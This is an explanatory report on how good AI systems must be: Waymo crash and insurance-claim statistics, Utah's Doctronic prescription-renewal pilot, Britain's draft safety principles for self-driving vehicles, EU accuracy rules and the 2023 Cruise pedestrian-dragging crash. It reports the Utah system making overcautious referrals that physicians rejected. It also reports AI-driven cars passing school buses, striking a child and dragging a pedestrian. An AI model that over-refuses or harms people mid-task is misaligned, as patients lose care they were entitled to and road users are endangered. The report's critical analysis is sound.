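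Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier Waymo comparison, over 7.1 million miles, that corrected for this. The comparison found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. For minor crashes, the result depends heavily on the correction. A fleet with 150 crashes per 100 million miles would be 21 per cent below the official American rate of 190 and 61 per cent below the corrected estimate of 382. Crashes that set off an airbag are harder to overlook, so comparisons based on them depend less on the correction.

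A lower total can hide an increase in one type of crash, so Kusano and colleagues sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes in its review of the study that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Intersection collisions with a reported injury fell by 96 per cent (95 per cent interval 87 to 99), and those that set off an airbag fell by 91 per cent (76 to 98). Single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury also fell significantly. No type was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers, but this is weak evidence about the rarer types, because a few extra crashes would not have been statistically significant.

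Waymo controls the mileage figure, but small errors would hardly affect the estimated reduction in crashes. If there were really no reduction, the company could show one of 80 per cent only by reporting five times as many miles as its cars drove, or by hiding four of every five crashes.

A partial check is also possible without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. Suppose 40 in every 100 human crashes happen at intersections. If driverless cars cut those by 90 per cent and all others by half, 4 intersection crashes and 30 others remain, and the intersection share falls from 40 to 12 per cent. The paper's shares are consistent in direction with Waymo's rates, but they can't establish those rates, because a fleet with 40 intersection crashes and 300 others would also have a 12 per cent intersection share.

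Results for one operator don't apply to another. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers there. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, while Cruise had significantly more. At the time, Waymo's record covered only about a million driverless miles, and Cruise's about three-quarters of a million.

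### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a second measure, which doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied claims from 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. A summary quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles* gives nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, compared with 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Swiss Re derived those expected numbers from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving, and calibrated them by postal area.

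| Record | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, 7.1 million miles | Reported to police | 55% |
| Crashes, 7.1 million miles | Any reported injury | 80% |
| Crashes, 56.7 million miles | Intersection, any reported injury | 96% (87 to 99) |
| Crashes, 56.7 million miles | Intersection, airbag deployed | 91% (76 to 98) |
| Claims, 25.3 million miles | Property damage | 88% (78 to 95) |
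| Claims, 25.3 million miles | Bodily injury | 92% (72 to 99) |

The intervals for claims are slightly too narrow because they are calculated from the counts alone and treat the expected human numbers as exact. Both injury claims were also still open, and injured people can take months to make a claim. If three more claims arrived, the reduction in injury claims would fall to 81 per cent (55 to 94), which would still be a large improvement.

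Compared with newer human-driven cars, which brake automatically and warn of collisions, Waymo's reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Driving modern vehicles can therefore explain little of its advantage.

Claims also measure something closer to fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash enters Waymo's crash record but probably produces no successful claim against Waymo. The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that the reductions are real, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Waymo took part in both studies and supplied their mileage.

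### Deaths and dangerous behaviour without a crash

These records don't establish how often driverless cars kill people. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but deaths are much rarer. Waymo has since reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

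At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would drive that distance without a death about one time in nine. A record without deaths would be even weaker evidence of safety than this calculation implies, because the national rate includes fast rural roads, where deaths are more common than on the city streets where Waymo mostly drives. With so few deaths expected, the result would also depend on whether analysts counted a crash in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo.

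A crash record also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By November, the Austin school district had counted at least 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, and in December the company recalled its software to correct the fault. Earlier in 2025, it had recalled the software in 1,212 cars because some had hit gates and chains. The regulator opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

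The count of 19 illegal passes, like the clinic's two wrong renewals, doesn't show how often the error occurs, because the number of opportunities to make it is missing. If Waymos had met 19,000 stopped buses in Austin, the rate would be 1 in 1,000, and if they had met 500, it would be nearly 4 per cent. The rate for this fault should be measured per stopped bus rather than per mile. The cars could have an excellent crash rate over 200 million miles and still be unfit to drive near schools when classes let out, so a regulator needs to investigate particular faults as well as total crash rates.

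These studies also compare the cars with the average human driver, an average that includes people who are drunk or asleep at the wheel. A car could do clearly better than that average and still be worse than a careful, competent driver. The record pools years of software versions in a handful of mostly warm cities, so it is weak evidence about a new version in a snowy city.

### Utah's prescription pilot

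Utah's pilot is an attempt to build a record for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A wrong renewal can pass through a pharmacy unnoticed, unlike a car crash, which police, insurers and passengers all notice. In 2024, the state set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily suspend rules for companies that want to test AI. The office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and the launch became public in January 2026.

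The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, sets out how an AI system renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it refers her to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

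Schedule B, part 3C of the agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

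The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no pass mark for any of them. A physician agreement rate of 80 per cent would satisfy the wording as well as 99 per cent. Even with a pass mark, the approval rate would be hard to interpret, because it would rise if the system became less careful or if its patients became healthier. None of the measures counts harm to patients. Doctronic must separately report adverse outcomes, but only those "of which Participant becomes aware".

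The permitted drugs vary widely, from cetirizine, a hay-fever tablet, to apixaban, a blood thinner. News reports put the total at about 190, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one case per drug. If 10 of the patients took blood thinners and the system made no mistakes, its failure rate for those drugs could still be about 26 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a different rule, under which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would be a much better test because it would provide evidence for each class, but the signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

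The third phase would detect a moderate problem slowly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 5 of them wrong. A physician who reads a random 5 per cent of the renewals has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five errors, and one who reads 10 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance. Even then, she might not recognise the error.

### What the agreement rate measures

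Utah released results from the first five months, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

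| Per 1,000 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| AI referred the patient (280) | 193 | 87, calling the referral overcautious |

Physicians therefore agreed with about 85 per cent of all the system's decisions. If the system and the physician had each approved the same share of requests as in the pilot, but chosen them at random, they would still have agreed about 61 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result is about 0.61. This assumes that a physician who called a referral overcautious would have renewed the prescription.

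The 65 queried renewals matter most because they would have gone to the pharmacy without review. Not all of them were errors, since the physicians wanted more information, such as a recent blood test, and some of the missing tests would presumably have been normal. Utah's office welcomed the 87 overcautious referrals as appropriate for a new system. Such caution is right for most drugs, but not when a patient is about to run out of epilepsy tablets.

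Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure of 97 per cent, which is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information. This rule can only raise the agreement rate, because renewals that the first physician approved got no second review. If two physicians each approved 91 per cent of renewals at random, the same rule would produce a figure of 99 per cent, and requiring both to approve would produce 83 per cent. The second reviews suggest that some of the first physicians' queries were unnecessary, but 91 per cent is the better summary.

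Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 per cent of cases. That figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included the company's founders. Treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, which requires deciding whether a patient can safely stay on a drug. The measure also seems lenient. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 per cent of the same cases, so in at least 18 per cent the plans counted as matching although the diagnoses differed. Many complaints get the same treatment whatever the exact diagnosis, but a renewal may depend on one test result.

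Even on the right task, agreement with physicians is a poor measure of correctness. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 have failing kidneys but say they feel fine, and nothing the system collects reveals the problem. The system would renew all 20 prescriptions, the physicians would approve them, and the agreement rate would rise. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a good result for the system's judgment on the information it has, but reviewers who all see the same incomplete information can agree on a wrong decision. Similarly, in the Nigerian study, physicians who had only read the notes thought more highly of the AI's help than those who had examined the patients.

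A reviewer who knows what the AI recommended may also defer to it. A better test would have some physicians decide from the patient's full medical record without seeing the recommendation, then compare their decisions with the AI's. The state could also follow every patient for the length of the renewal and count hospital admissions, which would provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

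Another weakness is that the reviewers work for Doctronic, which organises the reviews. The agreement refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians". They may well be conscientious, since their licences matter to them, but their employer needs a high agreement rate before it can stop using them. The price of a renewal also limits the time for review. Becker's Hospital Review gives the price as $4, which would pay for two minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour.

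### Whether anyone would hear about a harm

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

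A record with no reported incidents is reassuring only if incidents would be reported. The physician who first prescribed a drug gets no alert when Doctronic renews it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company sends the renewal to Surescripts, where a doctor's software can find it, but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. Suppose a patient on a renewed blood thinner goes to hospital with a bleed. The hospital will treat the bleed, but it will report the incident only if someone there learns that an AI renewed the drug, suspects that the renewal was wrong, and knows whom to tell. Each of these steps could easily fail. Missing reports matter less during phase one, because a physician has approved every renewal and few patients have taken part.

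### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The board argued that at every renewal a clinician must consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians opposed letting an AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse.

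The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that their suggestions had led to changes. They added that the state would require consistent safety in phase one before starting phase two, and could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to review the data.

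The state's reply is convincing about phase one. While a physician approves each renewal, the main danger is that she approves too readily, which can also happen when a clinic's own staff prepare the renewals for her to sign. But the board objected mainly to what comes later, and there the state promised only to look at the evidence. Neither the reply nor the agreement specifies what result would count as consistent safety, so the board has good reason to worry that officials will decide what is good enough after they have seen the figures.

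The two sides also had different comparisons in mind. The board described the careful reassessment that ought to happen at every renewal. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, in which case a system that asks eight sets of questions might be an improvement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed this issue in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), when it considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. It compared the advantages of the full record with the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription.

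That comparison is the right one for deciding whether patients would be better off, but it requires knowing how often Utah's physicians now renew prescriptions wrongly, and neither the board nor the state gave that error rate in its letter. Without it, a 91 per cent agreement rate can't show whether the system is better or worse than present practice. The state could estimate the physicians' error rate by asking an independent panel to review a sample of renewals from ordinary clinics, mixed with Doctronic's, without telling the panel which were which.

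### The pilot in late 2026

The state kept the pilot running under tighter rules. The state's slides list outside validation of the reported data, stronger requirements on health records and clearer terms on liability. They also show that one drug was removed from the list, though HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) later reported that two were. One of the removed drugs treats irregular heartbeat, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian report that cites the Associated Press. Removing it was sensible, but the blood thinners that the report mentions as a concern deserve at least as much attention.

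In the summer of 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in October a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Nine months after its launch, the pilot had therefore produced no evidence about how the system performs without that check. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months.

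*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes further pilots that Utah has approved, which cover acne care and postpartum physical therapy as well as prescription renewals. An app from Nolla Health can now issue first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then spot-checks at least 10 per cent each month. Doctronic's results are not evidence that Nolla's system will perform well, because Nolla's system has to assess the skin and choose a treatment. Even if it made no errors with 100 patients, its failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. That rate would be far too high for a blood thinner but may be tolerable when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin.

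Nolla also met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so one objection to Doctronic's arrangement does not apply to Nolla's. A third company, August AI, plans to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions and needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Because its task is close to Doctronic's, the state could have the same outside physicians review both companies' renewals alongside a sample from ordinary clinics, and publish the number of patients with each result.

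## Consultations and public research on how good is good enough

Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't specify how good the system must be before physicians stop checking every renewal. Britain has tried to answer the equivalent question for self-driving vehicles before it authorises any. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them.

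### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three safety standards they considered for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver.

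An example with invented numbers shows how much these differ. Suppose careful drivers account for 90 per cent of all miles and have 1 injury crash per million miles, of which they cause 0.4 and other people cause 0.6. Drunk, tired, distracted or reckless drivers account for the other 10 per cent and have 11 injury crashes per million miles. The average across all drivers is then 2 per million miles.

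| Standard | Injury crashes allowed per million miles |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Fewer than 2 |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | Up to 1 |
| As safe as a driver who causes no fault accident | About 0.6, all caused by others |

A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would pass the average-driver test, although it crashes more often than the people who drive 90 per cent of the miles. Crashes on the miles it drove would fall by a quarter if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but would rise if mostly careful drivers bought it. A car could also pass on its overall average by crashing less on motorways while injuring more cyclists.

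The no-fault standard seems modest for one driver but is extremely strict for a fleet. *Automated vehicles* (2025), a submission from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), cites an estimate that a typical British driver covers about 285,000 miles in a lifetime. At the rate in the example, about 89 in 100 careful drivers would never cause an injury crash. But 1,000 taxis that drove equally well, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would cause about 20 such crashes a year.

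The careful and competent standard allows for some crashes. British courts already apply it in cases of careless and dangerous driving by examining what the driver did, not her crash rate. The table expresses it as a crash rate only for comparison. The government's main choices came to include whether to treat the standard as a rate or as a way of behaving.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that the government choose and publish a standard.

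### Two rounds of consultation

The government of the day proposed the competent and careful standard in a policy paper, *Connected and automated mobility 2025*. Of those who responded, 56 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. The 39 per cent may include both groups, so it doesn't measure support for any alternative. Many respondents also asked what "competent and careful" meant, so even those in favour may have had different standards in mind.

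The 2024 Act made the standard a legal minimum but left open whether to set a higher one. The government asked about this in a call for evidence in the summer of 2025. The Department for Transport received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, according to its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The organisations included 11 safety and road user groups, 9 insurers and 7 developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. The questions about the level of the standard were open-ended, so the summary gives no count of opinions for and against a higher standard.

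Respondents who thought the standard too low said it implied accepting the present number of deaths and was too lenient for machines that never get distracted. Others thought it balanced safety with early deployment. When the department asked what a higher standard would look like, many answers resembled descriptions of careful and competent driving, such as spotting hazards, obeying the rules and adapting to conditions. Some respondents suggested measurable requirements, such as being ten times safer than human drivers or reacting faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person.

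Several respondents doubted that a comparison with people was suitable at all, partly because careful and competent driving has no standard definition. Others pointed to limitations of the vehicles, including that they might vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. This is a serious concern for a fleet that shares software, because a single fault could make every car misjudge the same unusual junction, whereas one driver's misjudgment endangers people there only when that driver passes through.

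### What people said in six workshops

The government also commissioned research with the public, published as the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants questioned an expert, saw casualty figures and discussed how a good driver would handle various situations. Surveys before and after asked whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles.

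| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

This increase doesn't necessarily show support for the standard that the government later proposed. Workshop participants saw a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average, and the researchers report that people accepted the benchmark only when they understood that it was this high. Participants' own ideas of careful and competent driving ranged from the top 5 per cent of drivers to about half of them. The researchers recommend describing the benchmark as the standard of "only... the very best drivers". Under the government's draft, the comparison would be with drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules. In the invented example, such drivers could account for 90 per cent of the miles driven. Many participants may therefore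 have endorsed a stricter standard than the one in the draft.

Participants described good driving as behaviour, such as leaving space, staying calm and anticipating what others will do. They knew little about crash rates, and casualty figures mostly reinforced what they already believed. People who thought most drivers were careful saw the numbers as small for the amount of driving people do, while those who disagreed saw them as large. However, some rural non-drivers changed their minds after connecting the figures with how often they heard of accidents on a local road.

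Their judgments also depended on how they used the roads. Most participants in the driver groups thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but nobody in the urban non-driver group did. Rural non-drivers wanted automated vehicles to follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road, very closely. Rural drivers wanted them to cross road markings when safety required it, and some feared that rigid rule-following would frustrate other drivers into driving dangerously.

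When researchers described a road incident, participants rarely accepted excuses and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. This is closer to the no-fault standard than to the one most of them had endorsed. A regulator should therefore expect public anger after a crash even if the fleet meets the agreed standard. One participant argued for leniency, saying that we don't ban everybody from driving after one accident.

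When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 respondents chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world outcomes, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They didn't want companies to judge their own products. Utah's first-phase reviews, which Doctronic's own physicians carry out, would probably not have satisfied them.

The sample was small, and the researchers don't claim it represents the country. They recommend testing the wording on a representative sample. The workshops are better evidence of how people reason about the standard than of how many support it.

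### The ten principles

In June 2026 the government proposed setting the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers. It described what that involves in ten principles, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Purpose | What a self-driving vehicle should do |
|---|---|
| Driving well | Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code |
| | Keep control of the vehicle at all times |
| | Predict, detect and respond to hazards |
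| | Adapt to the road and the weather |
| | Behave predictably |
| Protecting other people | Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group |
| | Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk |
| | Interact safely with the emergency services |
| Staying within limits | Drive itself only within the limits of its design |
| | Suit the territory where it operates |

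The Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how the whole fleet performs. The Department for Transport also suggests using the principles after a collision to judge how the vehicle behaved, including when deciding on sanctions.

Most of the principles describe behaviour that an examiner could observe. Two British agencies, one for driving tests and one for vehicle approval, have already adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise human benchmark for automated lane-keeping, a driver good enough to enter driving examiner training. Some workshop participants similarly suggested the advanced driving test.

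The principle about improving road safety is different because it concerns results, and no examiner can tell from a test drive whether a vehicle will make British roads safer. The department expects that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will improve. Whether the fleet will be that safe depends on how well the tests sample what happens on the road. By the rule of three, a car that handles 1,000 test hazards without a mistake could still mishandle 0.3 per cent of hazards. If it meets one every ten miles, that is up to 300 mistakes per million miles. Most would probably be harmless, but human drivers in the example have only one or two injury crashes in that distance, so a dangerous car could easily pass the test.

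The expected improvement also depends on whose driving the vehicles replace. If they replaced only careful drivers and were exactly as safe, the number of crashes wouldn't change. If people also used them for trips they now make by train, the number could rise.

### Why the government declined to set a number

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined, partly because showing that a fleet meets such a standard takes a lot of driving, and Britain has little self-driving experience to draw on. The self-driving taxis that Uber and the British company Wayve launched in London in September 2026 still carry safety drivers, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). The department also noted that crash rates vary between types of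 road, and that police records miss some collisions and have been unreliable in some areas. It added that a target set too high could keep out vehicles that would have prevented injuries.

Another problem is that the Secretary of State wouldn't know a new vehicle's crash rate when deciding whether to authorise it, because the rate measures crashes that have already happened.

These are good reasons not to require a particular crash rate before authorisation. Kalra and Paddock's calculation supports this, since it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that automated cars match the American fatality rate. But these reasons are weaker grounds for leaving numbers out of the annual review, because the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles on American figures. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover that in about a year. A real fleet would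 have some injuries and so need several times that distance, which a large fleet could manage. Some respondents to the call for evidence suggested checks on design and testing before deployment, and comparisons with human drivers once enough data exist.

A numerical target could still be misleading if it used the wrong comparison group. The department cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that current vehicles can outdo the average driver, but careful and competent drivers are harder to beat. British crash statistics don't break down total mileage by how carefully people drove, so somebody would have to estimate careful drivers' crash rate before setting a target based on it.

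### Is the standard too low or too vague?

RoSPA wants automated vehicles to do better than a careful and competent driver, whose performance it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". It points out that even good drivers have lapses of attention, and argues that people forgive machines less readily than each other. It accepts that a higher standard may delay the vehicles' introduction, but considers the delay worthwhile because an early run of accidents could halt deployment and destroy public confidence. It does not ask for perfection, which it considers unrealistic in the short to medium term.

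RoSPA wants measurable improvements over the safest human drivers, but it thinks a single definition of "careful and competent" is neither feasible nor desirable yet, and expects court decisions to develop one. Both positions are reasonable but hard to combine, because a regulator can't verify that a car is better than the safest drivers without first deciding how safe those drivers are. RoSPA was responding to the 2025 call for evidence, so it had not seen the draft principles.

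In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles Statement Of Safety Principles Consultation*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their law firm's objections to the wording of the draft. The draft says that vehicles should seek to minimise risk, but the firm would require them to take active steps to do so. The firm also considers "being considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists a weaker standard than the principles are supposed to express. A car might slow down for a cyclist and still pass too close. A minimum passing distance would be easier to test than consideration, though it would cover only one situation.

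Workshop participants repeatedly complained that the phrase was vague. One said that 15 people had 15 different opinions about what it meant. A few respondents to the call for evidence noted that case law gives no absolute standard of careless or dangerous driving, and so none of careful driving. Courts cope with this because they judge each incident on its facts, but a carmaker has to know the standard before it builds the car. The ten principles help by listing what to assess, but they set no limit on how often a competent car may fail to spot a hazard.

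### The case against a higher standard

Industry respondents argued that nobody had defined a standard higher than careful and competent driving, or shown how to measure one. This is true, but the call for evidence didn't produce a clear definition of careful and competent driving either. If vagueness doesn't rule out the lower standard, it isn't enough to rule out a higher one. A regulator could also define a higher standard by basing it on a more select group of drivers, as the Dutch authority is considering.

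A better argument is that a higher standard would delay self-driving cars. Suppose these cars drive a billion miles a year in place of average drivers, who have 2 injury crashes per million miles. Cars that met the proposed standard would have 1 per million miles, preventing 1,000 crashes a year. Cars that met a higher standard would have 0.5, preventing 1,500 a year, but would arrive two years later. The higher standard would take until six years after the first cars could have launched to prevent as many crashes in total, and would be ahead after that. If the first cars would have improved to the same level within a few years anyway, the higher standard might never catch up. The department expects a higher standard to cause delay but doesn't estimate how long, and RoSPA doesn't estimate how likely an early scandal would be. Without those figures, neither side has shown that its choice would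 prevent more injuries.

Industry also wanted Britain to match a planned United Nations regulation that would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver. Manufacturers would also have to run a safety management system and submit a safety case. A common standard would let them reuse evidence across countries. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027, if it was adopted.

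techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* welcomes both the proposed level and the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets. The trade body calls the standard "genuinely demanding" but wants further guidance on what the principles mean. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from an association for transport technology, also supports the draft. So the critics and at least part of the industry agree that the wording needs more detail, though they would probably write different details.

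The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. In the following weeks, techUK said the department's next step was to analyse the responses. Parliament must approve the final principles before they take effect, and the government expects the wider rules for self-driving vehicles to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### Europe's "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Britain's draft instead sets a human standard of comparison, which Article 15 lacks, and gives no number. The two aren't alternative standards for cars, because the EU regulates automated vehicles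 mainly through its vehicle approval rules, as CMS explains.

Article 15 would matter more for something like the prescription system, if a European clinic used it and the law classed it as high-risk. Buyers and others can test a declared accuracy figure and may find that the provider overstated it. But the declaration is useful only if it uses a suitable metric. The provider could truthfully declare the system's overall accuracy and still tell the clinic almost nothing about the danger, because that figure barely changes when sicker patients make wrong renewals far more common.

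The word "appropriate" usefully covers everything from medical software to recruitment tools, for which no single comparator would make sense. The Act ties its requirements to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the acceptable level can rise as technology improves. The standard of a careful human driver is steadier but could become too easy for machines to meet. Standards bodies and regulators will have to define "appropriate" more precisely for each use, and they will face much the same choice of comparator that Britain has faced with self-driving cars.

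### Choosing between average, good and ideal performance

The same three levels of ambition can be set in medicine. For stable patients, the clinic's doctors make 5 wrong renewals per 10,000 requests. Suppose an unhurried doctor who always reads the whole record would make 2, and an ideal doctor would miss nothing that the record reveals. The system with physician review makes 2, so it does better than the clinic's average, matches the unhurried doctor and falls short of the ideal one.

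Comparing an AI system with average practice shows whether replacing that practice would reduce harm overall. But a system that beats the average may still be worse than a patient's own doctor, and if average practice is bad, a bad system could pass. A good doctor's performance is therefore a better minimum for approval, with the average kept as a check on the overall benefit. Requiring ideal performance on every case would probably keep out systems that could help people. That requirement is more reasonable for tasks that ordinary software can do every time, such as noticing that a blood test is missing from the record.

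Surveys can help with part of this choice by showing which words people understand, whose evidence they trust and whether they would use a system. The Department for Transport cites an earlier survey by DG Cities, one of the organisations behind the workshops, which found that setting the standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. That is a reason to consider a higher standard, but it doesn't show that manufacturers could meet one or that the extra safety would outweigh the delay. A majority of drivers also can't decide on their own how much risk pedestrians should bear.

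The answers also depend on what people know. A survey could ask Utah's patients whether they would accept 2 wrong prescription renewals in 10,000 to get their tablets the same day. To answer sensibly, they would need to know how often their own doctors make wrong renewals.

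## What regulators and courts have punished

Regulators and courts have had to deal with AI failures without a settled standard for how competent the systems must be. A case can depend on the system's competence, what the company said about it, or how carefully someone relied on it. If the prescription system renewed a dangerous drug, for example, the state might suspend the service, fine the vendor for advertising it as error-free, or discipline the physician who approved the renewal without opening the record. So far, misleading statements seem to have led to fines more readily than bad performance has, but the largest payments have followed injuries.

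### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the impact for a side collision and so tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles.

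A fault this rare could easily escape a test based on crash rates. It would add 1 to 10 such collisions per 100 million miles. American drivers have 77 reported injuries over that distance, so a car with the fault could still be safer than the average driver. Ruling the fault out would take 30 to 300 million miles without an occurrence, by the rule of three. But the taxi clearly failed if the standard concerns behaviour, because a careful driver who had just run somebody over would not drive on with her under the car.

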